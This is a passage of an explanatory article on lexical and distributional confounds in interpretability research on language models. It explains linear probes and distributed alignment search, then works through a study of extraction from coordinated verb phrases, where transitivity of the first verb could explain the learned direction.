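# Lexical and Distributional Confounds in Claims That a Learned Subspace Encodes a Linguistic Property

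## What it means to find a linguistic property in a subspace

In research on language models, a learned subspace is one or more directions in a model's internal vectors, found by training, along which two classes of input differ. Linguists and computer scientists use such subspaces as evidence that a model encodes a property of language, such as whether a subject is singular or plural, or whether a question is well formed. But two classes of sentence that differ in grammar nearly always differ in their words too, so a direction that separates them may reflect the difference in words rather than the grammar.

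### Hidden states and word vectors

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and most current models predict the next token. Nearly all of them are Transformers, in which each token starts as a list of numbers (a vector) from a fixed table. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update, using the vectors of other tokens in the text, and adds it to a running total called the residual stream. A hidden state is the running total at one token after one layer. BERT, a much-studied model that is small by current standards, has 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers.

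In *CausalGym*, a set of tests for interpretability methods, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) infer from this design that anything in the input that affects the output must be present in the residual stream at some token in every layer, since it has no other route. A researcher who searches every layer and position should therefore find it somewhere.

The verb "ran" appears in both "the bakery she ran" and "the night she ran". A static word embedding, such as GloVe or fastText, uses the same vector for "ran" in both phrases. Training derives that vector from the words that tend to occur near "ran" in a large body of text, so it reflects nothing about the particular sentence. A contextual representation is the model's hidden state for "ran", which differs between the two phrases because the earlier words differ. In a model that works from left to right, later words don't affect the hidden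 state, so it would be identical at "ran" in "she ran a bakery" and "she ran home". The hidden states would first differ at the next word.

How much context adds depends heavily on the property. *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations* (Hernandez and Andreas, 2021) trained classifiers on ELMo, an older contextual model, and compared its context-free word vectors with its first contextual layer. Accuracy rose from 37% to 84% on the harder task of finding which word in the sentence a given word depends on. For parts of speech it rose only from 92% to 93%, which shows that a grammatical label can be almost fully recoverable from the word alone.

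### Two ways to learn a direction

Both common methods rely on what Arora and colleagues call the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that concepts correspond to linear subspaces of a model's hidden states. In the simplest case, the subspace is a single direction, given by a vector a of length 1. The position of a hidden state h along that direction is the dot product h·a, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results.

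A linear probe learns the direction from labels. The researcher runs the model on many sentences, saves the hidden states, and marks each one as class 0 or class 1. The probe has a weight vector w and a constant c, and it computes the probability of class 1 as

1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + c)).

Training adjusts w and c so that the probe gives each labelled state a high probability of belonging to its correct class. The language model stays fixed. The probe assigns a state h to class 1 if w·h + c is above zero and to class 0 otherwise, so it separates the classes along the direction w.

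Many researchers would then say that the direction "encodes" the property behind the labels. Hernandez and Andreas define a subspace as encoding a task if the best probe restricted to that subspace is about as accurate as the best probe with access to the whole hidden state, and they used a tolerance of five percentage points. They state that any information that predicts the labels counts. The definition is sound, but it concerns labels, so if word identity determines the labels, a subspace that holds word identity encodes the task.

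Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead learns the direction from the model's behaviour. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as an extension of the interchange intervention. In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the model on a source input and records an internal value, then runs it on a base input, replaces the corresponding value with the recorded one, and looks at how the output changes. In an example from Arora and colleagues, the base is "The author near the senators", which calls for "is", and the source is "The authors near the senators", which calls for "are". If the replaced value holds the number of the subject, the model should now continue the base sentence with "are".

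DAS overwrites only the part of the hidden state that lies along one direction. With b for the base state, s for the source state and a for a direction of length 1, the new state is

b + (s·a − b·a)a.

Suppose hidden states had two entries, with base b = (5, 0), source s = (0, 10) and direction a = (0.6, 0.8). The base's position along a is 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 3, and the source's is 0 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.8 = 8. The difference is 5, so the update adds 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4) to the base, and the new state is (8, 4). Its position along a is 8 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 8, the same as the source's. Its position along the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6) is −4, the same as the base's. A full swap would have produced (0, 10) and also carried over everything else about the source sentence.

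The researcher starts with a random direction a, applies the update to many pairs of sentences, and adjusts a by gradient descent to maximize the probability the model gives to the source's continuation. The model's weights stay frozen. The method can also learn several directions at once, though the linguistic studies discussed here mostly learn one.

Interventions use directions because swapping the value of a single unit can fail when that unit holds a mixture of variables. Geiger and colleagues give a small example, a network that answers True only if both of its inputs are True. Its weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees before adding them, so each hidden unit holds a mixture of the two. When the network runs on False and True, and the first hidden unit's value is replaced with its value from a run on True and True, the output is −0.26. An output below zero means False, but changing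 the first input to True should have made the answer True. If the rotation is undone before the swap, each input has its own axis and the swap works.

A probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1, can serve as the direction *a* in the same update, and Arora and colleagues test probes this way. The methods differ in how training chooses the direction. Probe training finds a direction that predicts the researcher's labels, whether or not the model uses it, while DAS training finds one that changes the model's output when used in the update.

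### Transitivity, gaps and extraction

The running example comes from syntax. A verb is transitive when it takes a direct object, as in "baked cookies", and intransitive when it does not, as in "woke up". Many English verbs can be either ("she ate", "she ate candy"), so transitivity is strictly a property of a verb in a particular use, and the verb itself has only a tendency to be one or the other.

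In English an object normally follows its verb, as in "Mary bought the apple", but in "What did Mary buy?" the object comes first. Linguists call "what" the filler and the empty place after "buy" the gap. They call the process extraction, as if "what" had moved out of the verb phrase. *Structural, functional and processing perspectives on linguistic island effects* lists several other constructions with fillers and gaps, including relative clauses ("the apple that Mary bought") and exclamatives ("What an apple Mary bought!"). The dependency is easy to observe in a language model's predictions, because the sentence can end after "I know what she smiled at", while "I know that she smiled at" still needs an object, such as "it".

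In 1967 the linguist John Robert Ross described structures from which fillers cannot be extracted, now known as islands. One of his rules, the Coordinate Structure Constraint, applies to phrases joined by "and" or "or". Under its first part, a question word cannot replace one whole half of the coordination, which rules out "What did John buy a shirt and?" Under its second part, a filler cannot be extracted from inside one half, which rules out "The lute which Henry plays and sings madrigals is warped". According to Liu and colleagues, nobody disputes the first part, and it seems to hold in every language. The second part has exceptions. A filler can be extracted from both halves at once, as in "What did Peter buy last week and throw away yesterday?", or from just one half when reversing their order would change the meaning.

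Ross had already noticed cases of this last kind, such as "Here's the whisky which I went to the store and bought". He suspected they were not real coordinations and pointed out that "went to the store and bought" has a reading close to "went to the store to buy". Schmerling, in *Apparent Counterexamples to the Coordinate Structure Constraint*, showed that the two are not equivalent. Someone can go to the store to buy whisky and come home with something else, but it is a contradiction to say that the person went to the store and bought whisky and then deny the purchase. She sorted the exceptions into four types, including "gone and ruined her dress", which doesn't imply that anyone went anywhere, and "took an axe and gave her mother forty whacks". She did not settle on an analysis of these exceptions.

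In many of Schmerling's exceptions, the first verb is an intransitive verb of motion, such as "went" or "came". In most of the forbidden cases, the first verb has an object, as in "plays the lute". But she also accepts "Who did Lizzie take an axe and whack to death?" as English, even though "take" has an object. Transitivity and extractability are therefore separate properties, though they are correlated in these examples.

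### The inference and its missing premise

Boguraev and Mahowald (2026), in *Causal Drawbridges*, a study whose key experiment rests on 16 coordinated verb phrases, look for the difference between the permitted and the forbidden cases inside language models. One of their permitted examples is "I know what she looked down and saw", and a doubtful one is "I know what she hates art and loves". Imagine a direction that separates hidden states from many sentences of the two sorts. The usual argument from there runs:

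1. The learned subspace separates the hidden states of class A from those of class B.
2. The sentences in class A differ from those in class B in the target property, here whether they allow extraction.
3. So the subspace encodes the target property.

The conclusion does not follow. Put "whether the first verb has an object" in place of the target property. Premise 1 is untouched, and premise 2 remains true of these two sentences, since "looked down" has no object and "hates art" has one. By the same reasoning the subspace encodes transitivity. It would equally encode the presence of "down", or of any other word that turns up in only one class. An argument that supports all of these conclusions equally well gives no reason to pick the first. What it lacks is another premise:

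- The classes differ in nothing else that the subspace could carry.

A difference can confound the result only if it affects the hidden states under study. For example, if states at the first verb separate in a left-to-right model, the first verb itself could explain the separation, but the second verb could not, because the model has not reached it yet.

A lexical confound is a rival explanation based on a feature of the words used, such as their identity or transitivity. A distributional confound is harder to see. "Strolled" may never occur in a classifier's training sentences, but it appears in much the same contexts as "went" in other text, so its vector will probably resemble that of "went". The classifier can then label "strolled" correctly without having learned anything about extraction.

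Replacing the probe with DAS strengthens premise 1, which now says that swapping the contents of the subspace changes the model's output as predicted. The inference still has a gap, because a model can use word identity to compute its output. Geiger and colleagues found this in a BERT model that judged whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a subspace in the ninth layer where every swap had the effect expected if the subspace recorded whether the first word entails the second. They then searched inside that subspace for the identity of the first word alone, and swaps there succeeded 97 to 98% of the time. The apparent record of entailment was a pair of word identities stored side by side. In a different network, which compared pairs of objects for equality, the same check succeeded about 50% of the time, which is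 chance, so that network did seem to hold the relation itself. Both networks had scored perfectly in the first search, so those scores could not distinguish the two cases.

More recently, in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) learned directions for grammatical constructions in one language and applied them in others. They warned that, because the vocabulary matched across their templates, a direction might encode word translations instead of syntax. They then tried the interventions with different words to predict, found that the effects largely carried over, and argued on that basis against the translation account.

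The missing premise is that there are no other differences between the classes, and a researcher can only rule out the differences that come to mind. Liu and colleagues likewise write of experiments on human readers that "no experiment controls all factors". Researchers can still eliminate particular rival explanations, and they have four main kinds of test for doing so. Probes on static word embeddings measure how well the words predict the classes without sentence context. Validation that holds out whole items or whole words checks whether a classifier still works on vocabulary absent from its training. Matched-lexicon designs put the same words in both classes, so that only structure, meaning or context can separate them. Causal interventions with controls test whether the model's output depends on the subspace, and whether the same procedure would have produced a similar effect with arbitrary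 labels or on an unrelated task.

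## A worked case: extraction from coordinated verb phrases

Boguraev and Mahowald (April 2026) learned directions from phrases such as "looked down and saw", which allows extraction, and "baked cookies and won", which does not. They found that swaps along those directions changed three models' predictions, and used one of the directions to propose that English has two kinds of "and". They also found that the words of the first verb phrase, considered outside the sentence, perfectly predicted which group a phrase belonged to.

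### What people respond to

The phrases and their ratings come from Fergus, Belluck and colleagues (2025), *Islands Result from Clash of Functions*. They wrote 46 statements with two verb phrases joined by "and", such as "She woke up and thought of a great solution", and turned each into a question about the object of the second verb ("What did she wake up and think of?"). About 20 people rated each sentence from 1 (completely unnatural) to 7 (perfectly natural). Across all the tasks, 442 people took part.

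Their hypothesis starts from the idea that "and" normally gives two facts equal standing, as in "She drinks gin and eats steak." Asking only about the steak makes one fact stand out, which clashes with this equal standing. In "Alex ran to the store and bought apples," the running and the buying form one errand, so a question can single out the buying without a clash. If this is right, these questions should sound better when people see the two verb phrases as a single event.

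In the first experiment, participants judged whether each statement described one complex event or two separate ones. The more participants answered "two", the lower the matching question scored, but the ratings of the statements did not change. This difference in effect between questions and statements is called an interaction, and its coefficient was −2.68.

The second experiment measured the same thing indirectly. English speakers normally switch from "and" to "or" when they deny two separate facts, as in "She doesn't like to drink gin or eat steak". If "and" still sounds natural under negation, as in "She didn't wake up and think of a great solution", people are probably treating the two verbs as one event. Participants rated both versions of every item. The difference between the two ratings also predicted the question ratings (−1.13), and it correlated at 0.77 with the answers from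 the first experiment.

For the third, 40 new participants chose which half of each statement expressed the main idea, or answered "can't tell". Questions about the second half sounded better when more people had picked that half as the main idea.

The researchers then turned to transitivity, "for the sake of completeness", because many of the acceptable examples in the literature have an intransitive first verb. The first verb had no object in 18 of the 46 items and had one in the other 28. The object was a bare plural in 12 of those 28 and had an article or similar word in the other 16. Questions were markedly better when the first verb had no object, and statements again showed no such difference. The interaction was −2.66, almost the same as in the first experiment, but the two factors are on different scales, so the similar values don't mean the factors matter equally.

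Fergus and colleagues give several possible reasons for the effect, which they regard as compatible. An intransitive first verb may make it easier to see the two verbs as one event. It may also leave the second verb phrase as the more important one, and in their data transitivity correlated at −0.54 with the choice of the second half as the main idea. Or it may prevent a misreading. After "What did she bake", the listener can take "what" as the thing baked and then has to abandon that reading at "cookies", whereas "What did she go" does not lead to this mistake. They also allow that a purely syntactic explanation might be found.

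They could not say how much each factor contributes, because the statistical model did not converge when it included more than one. A fourth experiment kept the questions the same and varied only the preceding sentence, so differences in transitivity could not affect the comparison. The items that Boguraev and Mahowald reused in their work on models had no such control.

### From ratings to model scores

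Boguraev and Mahowald turned 33 of the 46 items into templates. They rewrote the questions as embedded questions in the past tense, so that "What did she bake cookies and win?" became "I know what she baked cookies and won". They also varied the opening words and the subject to generate many sentences from each item. The sentences people had rated therefore differed slightly from the ones given to the models. The researchers acknowledge this and expect it to matter little.

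A model can't be asked how natural a sentence sounds in the way a person can, so they compared its predictions for the next token with "what" and with "that":

- "I know what she baked cookies and won" should end there, if extraction is allowed, because "what" is the thing won.
- "I know that she baked cookies and won" can go on with "the", as in "the prize".

The wh-licensing score combines how much less surprising a full stop becomes, and how much more surprising "the" becomes, when "what" replaces "that". Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the token. A high score means the model has connected "what" with the empty place after the second verb. A score near zero means its predictions there are about the same with either word.

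Across 25 models, the correlation between these scores and the human ratings ranged from 0.54 to 0.80, so a linear fit to the scores explains between 29% and 64% of the variation in the ratings, depending on the model. The models reproduce a good part of the human pattern, so it is reasonable to look inside them for what produces it.

The search built on *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025), which had applied DAS to constructions such as embedded questions and clefts. In the new study, Boguraev and Mahowald first tested whether models handle extraction from coordinated verb phrases with the same machinery as ordinary questions. They report that models do, and that something blocks this machinery to an extent that depends on the phrase. In their next experiment, they looked for this blocking.

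### Learning the direction that blocks extraction

They used three small models: gpt2, pythia-410m and Qwen2-0.5b. From the templates they picked eight phrases that people find acceptable and eight that people reject, matching the groups for length in tokens and choosing phrases on which people and models broadly agreed. They built the training sentences from six phrases in each group and held out the other two. They ran the whole procedure with five random seeds.

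In each pair, the base was a rejected sentence and the source was an accepted one. For example, the base might be "I know what she baked cookies and won" and the source "I know what she looked down and saw". DAS searches for a direction along which a swap makes the model predict the end of the sentence after "won", as it does after "saw". The source was always the accepted sentence because a rejected one has no grammatical continuation to use as a target. Neither a full stop nor "the" would make "I know what she baked cookies and won" grammatical.

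Each training run used 400 distinct sentence pairs, but the variety comes from the subjects and opening words. With six phrases on each side, there are at most 36 ways to pair them, and only 12 phrases from which to learn what the two groups have in common.

The researchers learned a separate direction at each layer and at each word position from the first verb to the second. Besides the output of each Transformer block, they examined its attention module, which brings in information from other tokens, and its MLP, which processes each token separately. They then ran 100 sentences built from each phrase through the model, including the doubtful phrases and those left out of training, and recorded where the hidden states fell along each direction. If a direction captures how strongly a phrase blocks extraction, the phrases should fall along it in order of that strength, with the doubtful ones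 in the middle.

They had expected the effect mainly at the second verb, "since that is the point at which the extractability becomes clear". Swaps there changed the predictions, but so did swaps at the first verb, to varying extents in all three models. The effect stayed weak in pythia-410m and Qwen2-0.5b until the final position, while in gpt2 it was strong from the words just after the first verb onward.

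At the first verb, the model has processed only "I know what she baked" or "I know what she looked". There is no coordination yet from which "what" could be extracted, so the swap can only transfer information about the first verb or the words before it. After seeing the result, Boguraev and Mahowald came to a similar conclusion. They suggested that the first verbs in the accepted group are "less transitive, semantically lighter", and that models use this difference as an early cue, much as human readers use a verb to anticipate what will follow.

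The positions also correlated strongly with the models' wh-licensing scores, which is good evidence that the directions track something graded. In an appendix, the researchers compared the same positions with the human ratings and found even higher correlations at most positions. They call this result exciting and preliminary, and say it agrees with earlier work in which language models' internal states aligned strongly with human behaviour.

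### What the first verb phrase gives away

To support their explanation of the early effect, Boguraev and Mahowald trained a logistic regression on GloVe vectors, which contain no information about the surrounding sentence. They used item-out validation, testing the classifier on each of the 16 phrases in turn after training it on the other 15. The classifier labelled 12 phrases correctly (75%) from the first verb alone, and all 16 from the average of the vectors in the first verb phrase ("looked" and "down", for example). Because there are so few phrases, the reliability of the 75% figure needs separate attention.

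They present this as evidence that the first verbs and their complements differ between the groups, but it is equally a reason to doubt what the learned direction encodes. If the average of two or three context-free vectors is enough to separate the groups, a direction in gpt2 can separate them without representing anything about extraction. The researchers say that with their method they cannot "rule out surface correlates such as transitivity".

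Their full list of training phrases shows how close a correlate transitivity is. The last column, added here, gives the object of the first verb, if there is one.

| Phrase | Human rating | gpt2 | pythia-410m | Qwen2-0.5b | Object of first verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Acceptable** | | | | | |
| looked down and saw | 6.29 | 6.75 | 5.68 | 4.90 | none |
| went home and got | 6.26 | 4.70 | 5.58 | 5.04 | none |
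| came back and talked about | 6.17 | 5.17 | 5.29 | 5.89 | none |
| woke up and smelled | 6.16 | 5.76 | 5.85 | 7.13 | none |
| ran out and got | 5.89 | 2.99 | 5.48 | 4.69 | none |
| woke up and thought of | 5.79 | 6.35 | 6.86 | 7.06 | none |
| drove to the market and bought | 5.24 | 4.29 | 3.13 | 4.66 | none |
| sat back and enjoyed | 5.00 | 5.99 | 4.28 | 3.80 | none |
| **Unacceptable** | | | | | |
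| cooked dinner and read | 2.76 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 1.17 | dinner |
| called his boyfriend and painted | 2.28 | 0.25 | −0.65 | 0.01 | his boyfriend |
| played soccer and planted | 2.22 | 0.95 | 1.80 | −0.57 | soccer |
| baked cookies and won | 2.16 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.08 | cookies |
| ate candy and developed | 2.11 | −0.76 | 0.19 | 1.34 | candy |
| read a magazine and enrolled in | 2.11 | 1.97 | 1.55 | 1.31 | a magazine |
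| loved painting and enrolled in | 2.00 | 0.53 | 1.05 | 1.27 | painting |
| picked strawberries and wrote | 1.89 | 0.37 | 0.82 | 0.59 | strawberries |

The first verb has an object after it in all eight unacceptable phrases and in none of the eight acceptable ones. "Home" in "went home" indicates where she went, and "to the market" is a prepositional phrase, so neither is an object. The presence of an object therefore separates all 16 phrases correctly, including whichever four were left out of training, so success on those four cannot show that the direction encodes extraction rather than transitivity.

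The GloVe scores fit this pattern. A vector for the verb alone can reflect only the verb's general tendency to take an object. The words after the verb show whether it has an object in a particular sentence, and the classifier made no mistakes when given those words.

The groups also share no words except "and". This matters for pythia-410m and Qwen2-0.5b because their strong effects come at the end of the phrase, where the hidden state can reflect the second verb. At least four of the second verbs in the unacceptable group ("wrote", "won", "painted" and "read") can end a sentence without an object. For example, "I know that she cooked dinner and read" is a complete sentence, so a full stop is already fairly likely in the version with "that", and changing "that" to "what" can't raise its probability as much. This lowers the wh-licensing score for a reason unrelated to islands.

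This also makes the high correlations with human ratings look less surprising. Suppose a direction encoded only whether the first verb had an object, with 1 for no and 0 for yes. Over these 16 phrases, it would correlate at 0.98 with the human ratings and at about 0.93 with the wh-licensing scores of each of the three models. It would even reproduce the odd finding of a closer match with people than with the models, because the human ratings vary less within each group. Boguraev and Mahowald also included the intermediate phrases in their correlations, and those phrases are the informative ones because a direction that encoded only the object would put them in two clumps instead of spreading them out by degree.

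The perfect alignment between transitivity and acceptability does not hold for English in general. In *Combined Constructions Must be Compatible*, a larger follow-up to the 2025 ratings, Fergus and Goldberg used 96 items, 36 with an intransitive first verb and 60 with a transitive one, and kept data from 615 people. With more items, they could fit the models that had failed before. An intransitive first verb raised ratings by 1.33 points more for questions than for statements. The two kinds of first verb phrase did not differ reliably in length, so length does not explain the effect.

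Main idea and single-event construal still predicted the question ratings after Fergus and Goldberg controlled for intransitivity and how common the first verb phrase is. The coefficient for main idea fell from 1.32 to 0.94, and the one for explicit judgements about events from 0.41 to 0.32. Intransitivity remained significant in every model. People seem to respond both to the structure of the events and to whether the first verb has an object.

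In the 16 phrases, by contrast, the average rating is 5.85 in one group and 2.19 in the other, a gap of 3.66 points. An effect of 1.33 points would account for little more than a third of that gap, yet transitivity predicts the group for every phrase. This is probably because choosing phrases from the two ends of the scale favours those with all of the helpful factors or none, so factors that are only loosely related across English vary together in the sample.

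### Two kinds of "and"

The last experiment in *Causal Drawbridges* tests what a learned direction encodes by applying it to ordinary text. Boguraev and Mahowald cut the Project Gutenberg collection into chunks of eight tokens, the length of their own sentences, and drew 100,000 chunks at random. They ran gpt2 on each chunk and recorded where its hidden states fell along the direction they had learned at "and" in layer 6. Which end of a direction corresponds to "extractable" is arbitrary and can differ between seeds, so they flipped directions where necessary to make all five agree. They then put the values on a common scale, averaged them, and read the chunks with the highest and lowest averages.

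The researchers found "he had crept up and stolen" and "men look up and see" at the extractable end. They found "we offer you meat and bread" and "the groom's books and papers" at the other. They argue that "and" links two steps of one event in the first pair but only lists things in the second. Other words seemed to support this idea. "To", "for" and "just" appeared at the extractable end, and the researchers read them as marking purpose, consequence and immediate sequence. "Or", "nor" and list punctuation appeared at the other end.

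From this they propose that "and" itself is represented differently in the two cases, as relational when extraction is possible and as purely logical when it isn't. Earlier linguists drew similar distinctions. Ross doubted that phrases like "went to the store and bought" were real coordinations, and Andrew Kehler argued in 2002 that extraction is possible when the two verb phrases form a natural sequence or a cause and its effect, but not when they are merely parallel. Boguraev and Mahowald call their analysis qualitative and noisy, and propose experiments on human readers to test it.

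Their printed examples also allow a simpler explanation, which they do not discuss. A direction trained on these phrases could separate them by the word just before "and", regardless of what "and" means. In six of the eight acceptable training phrases, that word is a particle ("down", "up", "out" or "back"), and in the other two it is "home" and "market". In all eight unacceptable phrases, it belongs to the object ("strawberries", "painting", "cookies", "candy", "magazine", "soccer", "boyfriend" and "dinner").

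The paper's main text gives seven examples from each end of the direction. At the extractable end, "and" is the relevant word in three examples and follows "up" each time. "To" is the relevant word in two, "we sat down to make" and "hands reached down to catch", and follows "down" in both. "For" appears in "I think we're in for a", an idiom that expresses no consequence, but it follows "in", another short word of the same type. Only "just", in "what he had just heard", breaks the pattern. At the other end, the relevant word or comma follows a noun in every example. "And" follows "meat", "books" and "meat", "or" follows "cash" and "stool", "nor" follows "wife", and the commas separate a list of animals.

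So far both readings fit, because verb phrases ending in "up" tend to come before another verb, and nouns before another noun. The appendix lists the 75 most extreme chunks at each end, and some of these fit one reading better than the other. "Walking back and forth", "pacing back and forth", "went in and out" and "wanders to and fro" are near the top of the extractable list. In these phrases, "and" joins two direction words, with no second verb phrase and no purpose or consequence. They have no obvious relational "and", but the word before "and" is the kind that the training phrases would favour.

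The unextractable list has the opposite mismatch, in "my breast and yelled" and "grain and fed". A verb follows "and" in both, so "and" appears to join verb phrases, as in "crept up and stolen". But a noun comes before it, and both chunks fall at the same end as "meat and bread". A defender of the meaning-based account could reply that beating one's breast and yelling are parallel actions, and Kehler says extraction from that kind of coordination is impossible. That would explain these two chunks but not "back and forth".

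The particle reading is also too narrow. The extractable list includes "he went and hid", "we turned and stood" and "Mr. McCool goes and gives", in which a bare verb comes right before "and". Like "crept up and stolen", these phrases have no object between the verb and "and". A direction that responds to the absence of an object would cover nearly all these examples, and the same feature also sorts the 16 training phrases.

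Because gpt2 processes text from left to right, it is even harder to separate the meaning of "and" from the words before it. When gpt2 reaches "and" in "he had crept up and stolen", it has not yet processed "stolen". Its hidden state can encode a prediction of the next words, and that prediction may well amount to a sense of "and", but it can depend only on the words up to that point. In the training phrases, those words always include an object in one group and never in the other.

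## When a surface feature is a confound and when it is part of the property

Whether the first verb has an object could explain how the direction learned by Boguraev and Mahowald sorts phrases. The object may not be a confound, though, because people also find questions involving extraction from these phrases worse when the first verb has an object. The direction may reflect either an accident of the sample or something that really affects extraction.

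### What makes a feature a confound

A surface feature is a confound for the claim that a subspace encodes a target property if it meets three conditions:

- It varies with the target property in the researcher's sample.
- The hidden states under study can carry it.
- It is neither the target property nor a part of it.

A surface feature can be a confound even if it correlates with the property only in the sample. Schmerling's question about Lizzie and the axe is acceptable even though "take" has an object, but the 16 phrases include no such case. The model and the position determine what the hidden states can carry. Deciding whether a feature is part of the property is harder, because linguists may disagree about what the property is.

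The simplest confound is word identity, as when "cookies" appears in only one class. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2026) probed 25 models and found that word identity is prominent in early layers and weakens with depth. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) instead found that probes for the input token did worst around the middle layers, partly recovered, and then declined again near the output.

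They also compared each sentence with a paraphrase and with a distractor that shared many of its words but had a different meaning. At every depth, some sentences lay closer to the distractor than to the paraphrase. These errors were most common in the middle layers, where the token probes also did worst. A probe's failure to recover words from a layer therefore doesn't show that the layer is free of lexical influence.

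Features of word classes can confound a result even when no word repeats. Apart from "woke", every first verb in the 16 phrases occurs only once in that position, so memorizing first verbs would help little with held-out phrases. A feature such as "usually takes no object" would help a lot, and models do learn such features. *Humans and transformer LMs* (2026) reports that GPT-2 learns argument-structure classes, groups of verbs that allow the same pattern of subjects and objects, before it learns the patterns of individual verbs.

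Different words can also resemble each other in the contexts where they occur. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) considers this similarity as an alternative explanation to generalization from sentence form. The study compared the nouns in its experiments with the usual subjects and objects of existing English verbs, and found that some sets of nouns matched familiar verbs better than others. If people or models generalize by treating a verb like a familiar one, they should do worst in the first of the three experiments and best in the third, but the differences between noun sets should not matter if they rely on form. A distributional confound can therefore lead to a distinct prediction that researchers can test.

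Other confounds have little to do with vocabulary. Liu and colleagues found one in a standard design for measuring island effects, which compares four sentences to separate the effects of a long dependency and a complex noun phrase. In "Who did you hear that the CEO promoted?", two noun phrases stand between "who" and the gap. "Who did you hear the statement that the CEO promoted?" has three, and the two control sentences, which ask about the subject of "heard", have none. Adding "the statement" therefore lengthens the dependency only in the supposed island, and that extra length could explain why that sentence sounds so bad.

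### Distance and depth in syntactic probes

Distance causes similar trouble inside language models. Linguists often draw a sentence as a tree that connects each word to the word it depends on, such as a subject to its verb. In 2019 John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced the structural probe, which looks for a subspace where distances between hidden states match distances in this tree. For the hidden states hᵢ and hⱼ of two words, the probe computes

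‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖².

Training adjusts the matrix B until this distance is close to the number of links between the two words in the tree. An algorithm then connects all the words so that the total distance is as small as possible, and the researcher checks which links are correct.

In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) trained this probe and a later variant on annotated English web text, using hidden states from Mistral-7B, Llama 2 7B and BERT-large. Both probes were less accurate when linked words were further apart or deeper in the tree. The predictability of the words had little effect on accuracy.

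Long dependencies in natural text often contain extra nouns, and these might cause the errors rather than the distance itself. The researchers therefore generated sentences such as "The mouse quickly and silently moves", where adverbs separate the subject from the verb without adding a noun. A distance of three words lowered accuracy by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Extra nouns also caused errors. When one stood beside the verb, as in "The mouse by the cat moves", the probes tended to connect the verb to both nouns and gave more wrong answers than right ones.

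Distance meets all three conditions for a confound. In the training text, linked words are most often neighbours, so closeness predicts the labels. The hidden states evidently carry information about distance, and standing next to a verb doesn't make a noun its subject. A probe can therefore score well on ordinary text partly by favouring neighbours. But proximity can't explain the whole result, because the probes did far better than a baseline that used distance alone. Diego-Simón and colleagues also suggest that the models may encode some of these links poorly, or in a curved form that a linear probe can't capture.

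Depth is different because it is part of the tree that the probe is supposed to recover. Poor accuracy on deep words limits what the probe finds, but it can't explain away the probe's successes. Depth can still confound a comparison between constructions, especially when it varies with distance. In "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", the deepest subject and verb ("fox" and "protects") are adjacent, while the outermost pair is far apart. When the researchers added levels of nesting but kept subject and verb adjacent, accuracy fell. Without that control, the probes' higher accuracy on the inner pairs might suggest that depth helps.

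### A rival, a step or a part

Suppose a direction separates sentences with singular subjects from sentences with plural ones. If every plural subject in the sample referred to people ("the authors") and every singular one to a building ("the bakery"), a direction that encodes whether the subject is a person would separate them too. Reference to people is a confound here because it has no connection with number, and adding "the author" and "the bakeries" to the sample would show whether it explains the separation.

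The final "-s" in "authors" is more closely connected to number. A model may well use it to detect that the subject is plural, which would make it a step in the computation. But the "-s" isn't what makes a subject plural, since "the sheep are" has a plural subject without it. Requiring "are" instead of "is", however, is part of what makes an English subject grammatically plural, so a direction that encoded this requirement would encode part of number itself.

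If the subspace holds a rival feature, the researcher's claim is wrong. If it holds a step in computing the property, the model does use the feature, but the researcher has mistaken an input to the computation for its result. A swap along the direction may still change the output as predicted, as long as the test sentences include no words like "sheep". If the subspace holds part of the property, the claim is correct but incomplete. Only rivals and steps are confounds under the definition above.

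### Part of speech: most words give the answer

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) measured how much knowing a word reduces uncertainty about its part of speech. For English, the uncertainty before seeing the word was 3.61 bits, equivalent to a choice among about 12 equally likely labels. A fastText vector for the word, with no sentence context, reduced this to 0.39 bits, and BERT's contextual representation to 0.23 bits. Context mainly helps with words such as "love", which is a noun in "love is blind" and a verb in "they love jazz".

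Word identity is part of the property if the claim is that a model has stored the fact that "the" is a determiner, because that fact is about the word. But if the claim is that the model works out parts of speech from the sentence, word identity is a confound that could account for most of the probe's accuracy. The relevant evidence then comes from ambiguous words, because their part of speech depends on the sentence.

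A probe can accurately predict a word's part of speech from a representation that only identifies the word, so its accuracy alone doesn't show that the representation stores grammatical facts. When Pimentel and colleagues gave a probe an arbitrary code for each word, with no grammatical information in it, only 0.64 bits of uncertainty about part of speech remained. The probe had learned the parts of speech from about 200,000 labelled words.

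### Control: the verb decides who leaves

In "John told Mary to leave", Mary is the one who should leave (object control), while in "John promised Mary to leave", it is John (subject control). Only the verb differs, so a classifier that sees only the verb can learn to label these sentences correctly. This doesn't count against a grammatical account, because any correct account of English has to use the verb here. A model that ignored the verb and always chose the nearest noun would be right about "told" and wrong about "promised".

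The verb alone doesn't identify who leaves. John is the one leaving in "John promised Mary to leave", but Mary is in "Mary promised John to leave". The verb's identity is part of the target property if that property is the type of control the verb imposes. If the property is instead who leaves in a particular sentence, the model must combine the verb with information about which noun is the subject. A sample in which John always comes first can't distinguish these two properties.

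The model may represent what subject-control verbs have in common, or it may represent each verb separately. Distinguishing these possibilities requires testing the probe on verbs that were not in its training data, as *Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) does for control verbs.

### Coordination: why would an object matter?

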